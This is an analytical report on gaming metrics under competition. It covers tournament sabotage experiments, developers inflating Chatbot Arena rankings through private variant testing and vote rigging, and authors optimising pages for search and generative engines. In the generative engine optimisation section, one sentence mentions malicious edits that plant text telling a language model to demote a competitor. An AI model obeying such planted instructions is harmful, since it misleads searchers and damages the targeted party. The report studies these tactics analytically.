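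*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the formula for any number of contestants. When three contestants each have a cost of 1 per unit, each does 22.2 units of gaming, down from 25 in a pair, but the total rises from 50 to 66.7. Weak contestants may give up altogether. If two people can game at a cost of 0.5 per unit, anyone whose cost is 1 or more does none, so a contestant may be behaving honestly only because others are much better at cheating.

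### Sabotage

Since employees rarely admit to undermining colleagues, most of the evidence on sabotage comes from experiments. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) had 160 students, in 20 sessions of eight, spend half an hour preparing letters. The students filled in a form letter, printed it, addressed an envelope by hand and put the finished envelope in a box. They all then went round the room with a supervisor, counting the envelopes in each box and rating the quality of one of them on a scale from 0 to 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result, later counted and rated the envelopes too.

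One group of students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. A second group was paid the same way, with a $25 bonus for whoever came first. A third group had the same bonus, but pay depended on the other students' assessments as well as the supervisor's. A fourth group had peer assessment but no bonus. Its results didn't differ significantly from the first group's, so the table combines the two.

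| Average per student | Piece rate | Bonus | Bonus with peer assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes finished | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality by the other students | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The bonus alone added about one envelope per student, a borderline statistically significant difference. When rivals' assessments affected pay, output fell below the piece-rate level. Students also credited one another with two fewer good envelopes than the letter carrier did, and in nine cases a student reported that a rival had produced nothing at all. Students undercounted their most productive rivals the most. A student who had finished four more envelopes than the person counting could expect to be credited with a lead of only three. Students marked rivals down by about one envelope even when their assessments had no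 effect on anybody's pay, which Carpenter and colleagues suspect is an emotional response to competing.

Nobody tore up any envelopes, so the fall in output needs another explanation. Carpenter and colleagues asked the students whether they had expected the others to report their work correctly. Only 60% of those facing both the bonus and peer assessment said yes, compared with 88% of all the students. After adjusting for this answer, the researchers found no remaining drop in output, and they conclude that people worked less because they expected others to cheat them. That is plausible, but they asked the question at the end of the session, so some answers may reflect how it had gone.

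*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) let participants destroy each other's output, whereas the students in the previous experiment corrupted only the metric. Its 336 participants, also students, played 30 rounds in fixed groups of one employer and three employees. The employer chose the total wages and the gap $\Delta$ between the winner's prize and the losers'. In most of the sessions, each employee then chose an effort $e$, which raised their own output and cost $e^2/70$, and an amount of sabotage $s$, which lowered the output of both rivals and cost $s^2/20$. Luck raised or lowered each employee's output by up to 60.

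With these numbers, one more unit of effort or sabotage raises the chance of winning by 1/120. An employee who cares only about money sets the cost of the last unit equal to $\Delta/120$, which gives $e = 7\Delta/24$ and $s = \Delta/12$. At the largest gap on offer, 192, effort is 56 and sabotage is 16. Two others sabotage each employee, so 32 of the 56 units are lost. With a fixed wage, both effort and sabotage should be zero.

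Effort and sabotage rose with the gap, but less steeply than predicted. Widening the gap by 100 went with 11 more units of effort per employee instead of the predicted 29, and 4 more units of sabotage instead of 8. After subtracting the damage from sabotage, output per employee rose by 3 units instead of the predicted 12.5. The students playing employers chose the gaps themselves, so groups with wide gaps may have differed in other ways. Doubling total wages increased effort by about 9 units but had no clear effect on sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch point out that working harder both repays a generous employer and helps to win the prize, while giving up sabotage only repays the employer.

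Two changes to the experiment reduced sabotage. In the basic version, the instructions used neutral labels and average sabotage was 9.5. Describing the setting as a workplace and calling the activity "sabotage" lowered it to 7.1. Letting all four players exchange messages lowered it to 4.4 and raised effort from 34 to 44, largely because groups agreed on equal pay. Employers offered fixed wages in 60% of rounds with messages, compared with 29% without. The benefits had disappeared by the last round, when players had no future rounds to consider. In a version where sabotage was impossible, employers offered unequal prizes about 85% of the time, compared with 59% in the basic version.

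A little evidence comes from outside the laboratory. The economists Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied a change in soccer's rules that increased the reward for winning. According to a summary by Carpenter and colleagues, teams put more effort into both attacking and dirty play but scored no more goals than before.

### Facing a much stronger rival

In the contest model, an ordinary contestant puts in less effort when a rival becomes much better. Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, looked for this effect among professional golfers who sometimes played against Tiger Woods, the dominant golfer of the time. When he took part, their scores were about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament. According to Kellogg Insight, the effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump, and Brown found no sign that his rivals were taking more risks.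 She concluded that they weren't trying as hard.

Connolly and Rendleman (2014), in *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars*, argue that the design of Brown's study was faulty and that the effect vanishes once it is corrected. Brown had left out some tournaments. The more serious objection is that when a course is unusually hard one week, everybody scores worse. An analysis that ignores this counts each player's bad score that week as separate evidence that Woods discourages people.

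In *Do Tournaments With Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2020) found that top-ranked golfers who made it past the halfway cut scored six strokes worse on average in tournaments with Woods. The estimate fell to about 1.1 strokes when they compared each golfer's scores on the same course and adjusted for weather and prize money, so most of the gap was not due to discouragement. The standard error was about 1.0, so the remaining difference could easily be chance. For the first round alone, they estimated an effect of 0.7 strokes with a standard error of 0.35, which is weak evidence for Brown's view. They found no reliable effect on the top-ranked rivals of the golfer Annika Sörenstam or the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn.

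Brown's effect looks fragile, but these data can't rule it out, because the uncertainty over a whole tournament is larger than the 0.8 strokes in dispute. The model implies only a modest effect anyway. In the table, halving one contestant's costs reduces the other's effort by 11%. Golf also pays prizes down to about 70th place, so most players still had prize money to compete for.

Darts is a cleaner test because the first-round draw pairs stronger and weaker players at random. Brox and Goller (2024) analysed 4,776 matches in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*. Weaker players did worse as the gap in ability grew, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that stronger players will ease off, but they did slightly better. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites play worse under the pressure of a close match, or try harder against much weaker opponents because they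 dread losing to them.

The sports data show how effort responds to a stronger rival. They don't cover gaming, since a golfer's score is a good measure of golf and none of these athletes was gaming a metric. Applying the findings to people who pad sales figures assumes that they respond in the same way.

### Leagues, handicaps and more prizes

Firms can address unequal ability by having people compete only against their equals, but Lazear and Rosen show that workers won't sort themselves this way. At any level of effort, the expected prize is higher in the top league, so everyone wants to join it, and firms have to use credentials or past results to keep weaker workers out. A wide enough prize gap in the top league can also deter weaker workers, but then its members work too much. Brox and Goller cite a study of sales departments in which mixing abilities hurt performance under individual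 pay and improved it under team pay, so a firm may be able to keep its groups mixed by switching to team pay.

A handicap lets unequal workers compete in the same contest. In Lazear and Rosen's model, when the gap in ability is small, a handicap of half the gap makes both types of worker willing to compete with each other. If the more able worker would normally produce 10 units more, the other gets a head start of 5. The more able worker still wins more often, which reflects a larger contribution to the firm's output.

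Tests of handicaps have mostly been encouraging. Brox and Goller found that a head start in darts helped the weaker player, particularly in very uneven matches, and didn't make the stronger one play worse. They also cite research in which amateur golfers played better under handicap rules that accounted for ability. In an auction experiment they describe, however, favouring the weaker bidder made the stronger one bid less aggressively, which cancelled the overall benefit.

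All these tests count more effort as success, but more effort put into gaming is a worse result. If the organiser counts each unit of the weaker contestant's effort three times in the example with costs of 0.5 and 1.5, the two have equal chances, and each spends 25 instead of 18.75. The stronger contestant's gaming rises from 37.5 to 50 and the weaker one's from 12.5 to 16.7. The handicap removes the advantage of the contestant with the lower cost, but total gaming rises by a third. A handicap based on past results is also a metric, and players can game it by doing badly when little is at stake.

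Babington and colleagues describe a model by Stefan Szymanski and Tommaso Valletti, who note that neither of them would bother to run against Usain Bolt for a single prize, but that a second prize would give them a reason to try. As the favourite becomes unbeatable, the others behave as if they were in a separate contest for second place. Fan and colleagues study two unequal rivals competing on several tasks. They find that an organiser who must treat both alike gets the most effort by splitting the prize equally unless one rival wins by a clear margin.

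An organiser worried about gaming can narrow the gap between the prizes. In the contest between equals, giving the winner 75 and the loser 25 halves the gap and cuts each contestant's effort on gaming from 25 to 12.5. Equal prizes cut it to zero. But the same formula applies to useful work, so a smaller gap discourages that too. In experiments by Harbring and Irlenbusch, larger prizes for the winner increased both effort and sabotage. Changing the number of contestants made almost no difference, but people worked most productively when there was a balance of winners and losers.

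## Developers competing on a chatbot leaderboard

Companies that build AI models also compete for rank, because a high place on a well-known leaderboard brings users, publicity and funding. The most influential leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The goal is to learn which models people find most useful, and the metric is a score based on the votes.

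### How votes become scores

A simple average of win rates would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each chatbot $i$ has a strength $R_i$ and beats chatbot $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}$$

The site finds the strengths that make the actual votes most likely, then rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Only differences in strength matter, so a chatbot without opponents has no score.

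A chatbot's rank can also depend on which opponents it has. If voters prefer B to A 52% of the time and these are the only two chatbots, B comes first. Then a third chatbot, C, joins, which loses to A 70% of the time but to B only 60% of the time. If every pair gets the same number of votes, A wins 59% of its comparisons on average and B wins 56%, so A moves into first place although neither A nor B has changed. If the site showed A and B together far more often than it showed either with C, B would be first again.

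None of this could happen if votes followed the formula exactly, because then C could not be unusually hard for B in particular to beat. But real voters have different tastes and ask different questions. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes to measure the effect. Including or excluding one family of models shifted other models by up to four places relative to each other, though chance explains part of this.

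### Unequal access

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than rivals' models.

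"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies were testing many unreleased variants at once on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the score of the one they preferred. To count the variants, the researchers collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10, the start-up Reka had one and academic labs had none. These counts are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong developer.

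Access to data was also unequal. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt the model receives, but a company whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to request 20% of the prompts.

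The site had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models contained only 47. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% of open-weight ones, a smaller difference than in the other findings. Removal can distort scores because the prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and a retired model's score doesn't reflect how well it handles the newer mix. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

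To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with another AI model judging the answers. Against a fixed opponent, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, a relative increase of 112% from the first to the last. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The Arena data helped with Arena's kind of prompt but not with general knowledge, as one would expect from gaming.

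### Publishing the best of 27

Testing 27 variants and publishing the best score raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error. If the errors are normally distributed, each has a 0.974 chance of falling below 1.95 standard errors, so the chance that all 27 do is $0.974^{27}$, or about one half. The best score therefore has about an even chance of exceeding the true score by more than 1.95 standard errors, and the average excess is 2.0 standard errors.

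If a chatbot's opponents are about as good as it is and have well-established scores, the standard error of its score after $n$ votes is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or about 8 points after 2,000 votes.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, after 2,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 |
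| 50 | 2.25 | 17 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. It also shrinks if the site keeps collecting votes after the release. Another 2,000 votes would halve the 16-point excess, and it would vanish if the site counted only votes cast after the release.

A leaderboard overstates how good its top model is even if every developer submits only one model. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that the model with the top score has probably been lucky as well as good. On benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks, halving this overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

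Variants of a model usually differ in quality, so part of the gain from picking the best one is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measured score has a standard error of 8. The best of 27 will then score about 26 points above the average variant. About 16 of those points reflect a model that voters prefer, and 10 are luck. More votes would remove the luck but not the 16 points.

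Whether those 16 points count as gaming depends on why voters prefer that variant. According to a blog post, *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), the Llama 4 Maverick that did well on the leaderboard was an experimental version that Meta had "optimized for conversationality". Researchers noticed that it used more emojis and gave longer answers than the public version. Its score may have measured voters' preferences accurately, but the score was a poor guide to the public version.

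### LMArena's reply

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its strongest objection is that Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing with an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the spread determines the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena estimates the selection effect at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. The rough formula above gives 14, so LMArena seems to be right about equally good variants. According to The Decoder, its critics replied that versions of a model often differ in ability. Those differences make the total gain larger, but LMArena sees helping companies find their best model as a benefit of testing.

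A second dispute was over an experiment in which Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference. That is correct, but the leaderboard still gave every model a separate rank in early 2026, so two equal models could end up several places apart.

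On favouritism, LMArena wrote that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy hadn't made this clear. A university lab with only one model also gains little from being allowed to test several variants.

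LMArena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the figure at 40.9%. The figures differ largely because they define "open" differently. The current paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, which together come close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a reason for the unequal shares of data, but the data is just as valuable to the companies that get it.

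The remaining dispute is over the 112% gain from training on Arena data, which was measured on ArenaHard. LMArena noted that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation among models that haven't trained for a test may not hold for a model that has, so the gain on the live site is unknown.

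LMArena also promised to mark retired models clearly. If a company tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena would label the published score provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes after the release. The provisional label addresses the role of luck in private testing, but it doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' main demand, that every tested variant's score stay public.

### When rivals test too

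A developer could raise its score by testing many variants, tuning a model to please voters and training on past prompts while its rivals did none of these. Once rivals do the same, the advantages partly cancel out, and a developer that stopped would drop in the rankings.

If two companies have equally good models and each tests one variant, each has a 50% chance of scoring higher. If the first tests 27 variants and the second still tests one, all 28 scores vary randomly around the same value. The second company wins only if its single score is the highest of the 28, which happens about 4% of the time. If it also tests 27, its chance returns to 50%, but both companies now have to run 27 tests to get the same odds they had with one.

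Suppose instead that one company's model is truly 10 points better and each variant gets 2,000 votes. The table shows how often the better model ranks higher, assuming that all variants from the same company are equally good.

| Who tests 27 variants | Chance that the better model ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Neither company | 82% |
| Both companies | 96% |
| Only the company with the better model | Over 99% |
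| Only the company with the weaker model | 26% |

Unequal access harms the ranking most when only the weaker company can test many variants. The ranking is more accurate when both companies test 27 variants than when neither does, because the best of 27 scores varies less than a single score. However, testing 27 variants takes 54,000 votes per company. If the site gave all those votes to a single variant from each company, the standard error of each score would fall to 1.5 points and the better model would almost certainly rank higher.

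Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, study a version of this in which every entry is public. They prove that, with enough models and votes, a company gains by submitting another copy of a model that has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning. The copy gives the company another chance to win, and the competition it adds matters little by comparison. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. A company that enters five copies instead raises its chance to 5 in 14, or 36%. If all ten do so, each is back at 10%, and voters have 50 models to compare. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, one extra copy moved some models up by seven places or more.

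Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance. The site then caps each model's score at the lowest score among those the company ranked above it. If a company submits two copies of a model, the second can never finish above the first, so the company gains nothing if the second gets a lucky score. The rule could tempt a company to rank its models dishonestly. For example, a company that wants to win the open-weight category might rank its open model above a better closed one so that a bad score for the closed model can't lower the open model's score. The researchers propose applying the cap separately within each category to remove this temptation.

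### Votes that lower a rival

A developer can also gain by making a rival look worse, as the students did when they undercounted each other's envelopes. On Arena this requires dishonest votes, and the voter has to guess which anonymous models are being compared. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested such attacks on a copy of the system with about 1.7 million past votes, and found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's rank. Attackers did far better when they also voted in comparisons between other models, since most comparisons are of this kind and each one affects some rival's score.

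Fleisig and colleagues found that adding 10,000 strategic votes to a set of 100,000 could move a model up by as many as 20 places. Moving up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 strategic votes. They also tested two methods that need no dishonest votes. A developer can enter extra models that lose to its own model but usually beat a close rival, or it can ask many questions of a kind that its own model answers unusually well. Each method raised some models by up to 15 places.

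Both studies used past data and did not alter the live leaderboard, so they show what is possible but not whether any company does it. Fleisig and colleagues estimate that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, and Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. Verified accounts would make false votes harder to cast, and giving equal weight to different kinds of prompt would limit the effect of skewed questions. When wins by strong models were given more weight, the largest gain from extra entries fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly.

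### Why the competition may not settle

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) addresses the single-agent baseline by asking how many of a benchmark's tests a developer must train on to come first while all other models stay fixed. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) let the other developers respond and prove that ordinary benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium in which each developer settles on a fixed amount of training for the test.

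For example, suppose first place is worth 10, developer A's model is 2 points better than developer B's, and each point gained by training for the benchmark costs 1. If neither trains for the benchmark, B can take first place by spending slightly more than 2. A then spends a little to retake the lead, B spends more, and so on. B gives up once winning would cost more than 10. But then A has no reason to keep spending either, and as soon as A cuts back, B can return.

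Chen and colleagues show that an organiser can stop this by training every model on the same small set of relevant examples before testing it. This uses up the easy gains, so each further point takes more training. If a point now costs 6, B would have to spend more than 12 to win a prize worth 10. Neither developer then trains for the test, and the better model comes first. In a case study with open models of different sizes, after each model had received 3,000 steps of this training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. The method suits benchmarks with fixed tasks better than Arena, where visitors can ask anything. It also requires companies to let the organiser train their closed models.

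*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which companies with similar strengths tend to build similar chatbots, while companies with different strengths may specialise. If one company is four times as productive at coding as at writing and the reverse is true of its rival, each may invest only in its stronger skill, even though the leaderboard weights both equally.

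Arena's records up to September 2026 fit a mixture of the two. Some companies kept the same relative strengths throughout, but they tended to improve most where they had been furthest behind. Each additional 10 points behind the leader was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's lead over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and over the fiftieth by 66%. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused this, and they can't use their data to distinguish better models from models that are better at winning votes.

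The closer the scores, the more places a model can gain from a few points of luck or gaming. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first in early September with 1507 points, give or take 5, after 27,189 votes. All of the top ten had at least 1492 points, so the 16 points that a company can expect from testing 27 equally good variants could have moved the tenth model to first place. Only about one of those points would remain once the model had as many votes as the leader. The risk of an inflated score is greatest for new models, and Arena marks some of their scores as preliminary.

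Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. The organiser in Chen and colleagues' model wants only an accurate ranking at a low cost, whereas a company that sells evaluations also needs to keep its customers.

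## Authors competing for search rank and audience approval

Web searchers mostly click on the top few results, so web page authors compete for rank much as chatbot developers do. A search engine orders pages with a ranking function, a formula that estimates how well each page answers a query. The goal is to give searchers the information they want, and the metric is that estimate. In the single-agent baseline, one author edits a page while the others stay the same, and stops when another edit would bring too few extra visitors to be worth making.

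Some edits to a page help readers, while others, such as repeating the query's words, only raise its rank. Most researchers study "white-hat" edits, which *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) defines as changes that neither lower a page's quality nor harm search in other ways. White-hat edits aren't gaming by that definition, but searchers can still be worse off when several authors respond to the same ranking.

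### Ranking pages by relevance

Most ranking methods follow the probability ranking principle, that a search engine should list pages from most to least likely to be relevant. This order serves searchers best if the pages are fixed, all searchers value them in the same way, and no page's relevance depends on another's. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) asked in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* whether this order is still best when authors choose what to write with the ranking in mind.

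In Ben Basat and colleagues' basic model, each author writes about one topic, and only the top page for a query gets a reader. Suppose that of every 100 searches, 70 are about buying a bicycle and 30 are about repairing one. A lone author would write about buying and serve 70 searchers. If an equally able author joins, both write about buying, because each gets 35 readers on average and switching to repairs would bring in only 30. The second author serves no additional searchers, and the 30 searching for repairs still find no useful page. Even so, the researchers prove that no other ranking function does better than relevance ranking when there are two equally able authors and two topics.

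That changes if a page can cover both topics. Suppose a reader gets 90% of the benefit from a combined page, because finding the relevant half takes some effort. Relevance ranking always puts a page devoted to buying above a combined page for a query about buying. An author who writes a combined page while a rival writes a buying page therefore gets only the repair searches, worth 27. Both authors write only about buying, and searchers get a total benefit of 70.

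Suppose the search engine puts the combined page first in 40% of those contests. The table shows what an author earns from each kind of page.

| | Rival writes about buying | Rival writes a combined page |
|---|---|---|
| Buying page, ranked by relevance | 35 | 70 |
| Combined page, ranked by relevance | 27 | 45 |
| Buying page, with the 40% rule | 35 | 42 |
| Combined page, with the 40% rule | 52 | 45 |

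With the 40% rule, a combined page earns more whichever page the rival writes, so both authors write one and the total benefit rises to 90. The rule helps by changing what authors write. If the pages were fixed, it would make results worse, since a searcher who wants to buy a bicycle is slightly better off with the specialised page.

Relevance ranking can also fail when authors differ in ability, even if each page covers one topic. Suppose an expert could provide a benefit of 50 by writing about repairs or 49 by writing about buying, while a mechanic could provide 49 on repairs but only 1 on buying. The expert's repair page always outranks the mechanic's, so the expert writes about repairs and the mechanic is left with buying. Searchers get 51 in total, although 98 was possible. If the engine chose at random between pages of nearly equal quality, the expert would get only 25 from competing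 on repairs and would switch to buying, which would give searchers the full 98.

Ben Basat and colleagues prove that when authors differ in this way, relevance ranking can lead to an equilibrium barely half as good as the best outcome. With two authors, a coin-toss rule of this kind guarantees that the best outcome is at most 1.683 times as good as the equilibrium. The researchers assume that authors benefit exactly as much as their readers do, so nobody in the model gains by misleading anyone, and the whole loss comes from how authors choose topics in response to each other.

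### Whether authors settle down

Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018) prove, in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, that when a search engine ranks pages by relevance, authors who keep switching to pages that do better for them eventually reach an equilibrium in which nobody wants to switch again. Not every ranking method has this property, so a search engine that departs from relevance to get better pages may also get less stable ones.

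Authors in that model have no original page they want to preserve. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2025) studies authors who do. If two such authors strongly prefer not to change their pages, they may go through the same cycle as the two developers competing for first place on a leaderboard. One gives up and restores the original page, the other then undoes most of their own changes, and the first can again overtake them with a small edit.

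Competition can also be unstable when authors want one page to rank well for several queries at once. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) shows that an equilibrium need not exist in this case.

### Students who copied the winner

Real authors rarely know the ranking function. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, studied how people compete without knowing it by running contests among 52 students. In groups of five or six, students competed by writing pages of up to 150 words for queries such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Each student competed on three of the 31 queries for eight rounds and earned extra exam credit for ranking well. After each round, students could read their rivals' pages and see the rankings.

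Students who lost copied earlier winners. Among those who lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, pages gradually became more like the earlier winners' pages in their use of query words, variety of vocabulary and other features, whether they had started above or below the winner on a given feature. Raifer and colleagues used only the changes in the pages to predict which of the previous round's losers would win next. Their predictions were 87.8% accurate, compared with 75.3% for always predicting a loss.

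Raifer and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for copying. Suppose authors believe that the ranking score rises with some feature up to a peak and then falls, but don't know where the peak is. If a page with a value of 0.2 has lost to one with 0.6, the peak must lie above 0.2, so lowering the value further is pointless. The loser's safest move is a small step towards the winner, to the nearest value that could still be the peak. The winner should stay put because it may already be at the peak. Raifer and colleagues prove that this behaviour is an equilibrium if each author wants to minimise regret, the difference between what they got and what they could have got had they known the ranking function. The proof assumes that editing takes almost no effort, so it doesn't cover cases where the effort of editing keeps authors from settling.

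A change in the rewards may have increased keyword stuffing. At first, the winner of a round got two thirds of a point and everyone else got a third. Many students barely edited their pages, so from the fifth round the winner got a full point, second and third place got two thirds and one third, and the rest got nothing. The share of pages that annotators considered stuffed with keywords had mostly been falling before the change and rose after it, even though the ranking penalised such pages. The tournament model predicts that a wider gap between prizes will have this effect, but Raifer and colleagues had no comparison group with the old rewards.

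The share of relevant pages also fell during the contest. Raifer and colleagues see this as a sign of the harm this kind of optimisation does, but at least part of the decline came from a new flaw in the metric. All students in a group had started with the same relevant example page, and from the second round the ranking favoured pages that differed from it, so students added noise and irrelevant material. A lone author would have had the same reason to exploit this flaw.

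### Language models as authors

Contests among people are slow and hard to repeat. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) built a simulator, described in *CSP* and later renamed LEMSS, in which language models write the pages. Four or five copies of a small model, such as Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2, competed on each of 30 queries for 30 rounds. The prompts showed the models how earlier pages had ranked, instructed them to stay close to their original pages, and discouraged copying.

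The pages nevertheless lost more diversity than those in a similar contest among students. The choice of language model also affected how a contest unfolded more than the choice of ranking function did. A search engine that redesigns its ranking function may therefore have less influence on what authors write than the companies whose language models those authors use.

The comparison with students has a weakness, though. All the competitors in a simulated contest were the same model and differed only in the persona their prompts gave them, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. The students' pages may have stayed more varied because the students were different people, and not because people respond to competition differently from language models. A contest between several different models would help to separate the two explanations.

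### When every page uses the same method

Some search engines now use a language model to write an answer that cites web pages. Generative engine optimisation means editing a page to make it more prominent in these answers. Most studies have tested this by editing one page and leaving the others unchanged. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) repeated this test with more than 1,900 queries, on subjects ranging from video games to news, and then applied the same method to more of the pages.

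The methods barely worked even for a lone author. They included adding statistics or quotations, simplifying the language and putting a summary for language models at the top. Of 54 combinations of method and subject area, only three moved a page significantly closer to the front of the citations when GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and none did when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote them. The summary worked best, moving retail products up by 0.36 places on average. It left 61% of them where they were, raised 26% and lowered 13%. A product gained 2.77 places when it was moved to the top of the material that the model read, which is what traditional search engine optimisation tries to do.

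As more pages adopted a method, the average gain per adopter fell towards zero. Puerto and colleagues describe this as congestion, but much of the fall occurs because one page can move up only if another moves down. When all the pages use a method, their average gain has to be zero, however well the method works.

But authors have as much reason to keep editing as the two restaurants had to keep buying fake reviews. Suppose an edited page gains 0.04 places for each unedited rival, and that rival loses 0.04. An author with nine rivals then ranks 0.36 places higher by editing than by not editing, however many of the others edit too. Puerto and colleagues cite research that found a prisoner's dilemma of this kind with malicious edits, such as adding text that instructs a language model to demote a competitor.

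The benchmark measures only the order of citations, so it can't show whether readers gain or lose. If every author adds an accurate summary, readers may benefit even though no author does.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) added a measure of quality in *CHASE*, a simulation that starts with pages from C-SEO Bench. They used 20 queries from each of its six subject areas, with five to ten pages per query, and separate models to rank, rewrite and judge the pages. In each of 20 rounds:

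- Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the pages for each query.
- A statistical model compared the top 10% of pages with the rest on 25 features, such as length and number of citations, and picked the five features that best distinguished them.
- GPT-5.4 mini rewrote about 29% of the other pages to bring them closer to the winners on those five features.

Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the pages for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The rewriting model had instructions to move pages towards the winning profile, so they were bound to move that way. Gao and colleagues used a rank correlation to test whether the pages that fitted the profile best were also the best pages. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

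The correlation fell in all six areas, by an average of 0.068. The smallest fall was 0.018, for books, and the largest was 0.107, for general web questions. To check whether rewriting alone could explain this, Gao and colleagues reran three of the areas with randomly chosen features as targets.

| Change in correlation after 20 rounds | Targets taken from the winners | Random targets |
|---|---|---|
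| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

In each case, copying the winners' features weakened the correlation between rank and quality more than using random targets did, though random targets still produced about a third of the fall in news. The falls were modest, and the correlation remained positive everywhere. The pages did not generally get worse; average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail.

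The pages also didn't become much more alike, unlike those in the contests run by Mordo and colleagues. The instructions may explain the difference. Mordo and colleagues showed each model its rivals' text, whereas Gao and colleagues gave the rewriting model numerical targets for a few features.

The authors in this simulation don't anticipate what their rivals will do. Each one responds to the latest winners as if they would stay the same, and the ranking model never changes. Authors affect one another only through their rewritten pages, which can change who wins and which features distinguish the winners. Gao and colleagues also ran a version with no rewriting, but none in which one author rewrote while the others kept their pages. Their controls therefore show that the ranking incentive matters, but not how much having several authors adds to its effect.

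### Training on an audience's choices

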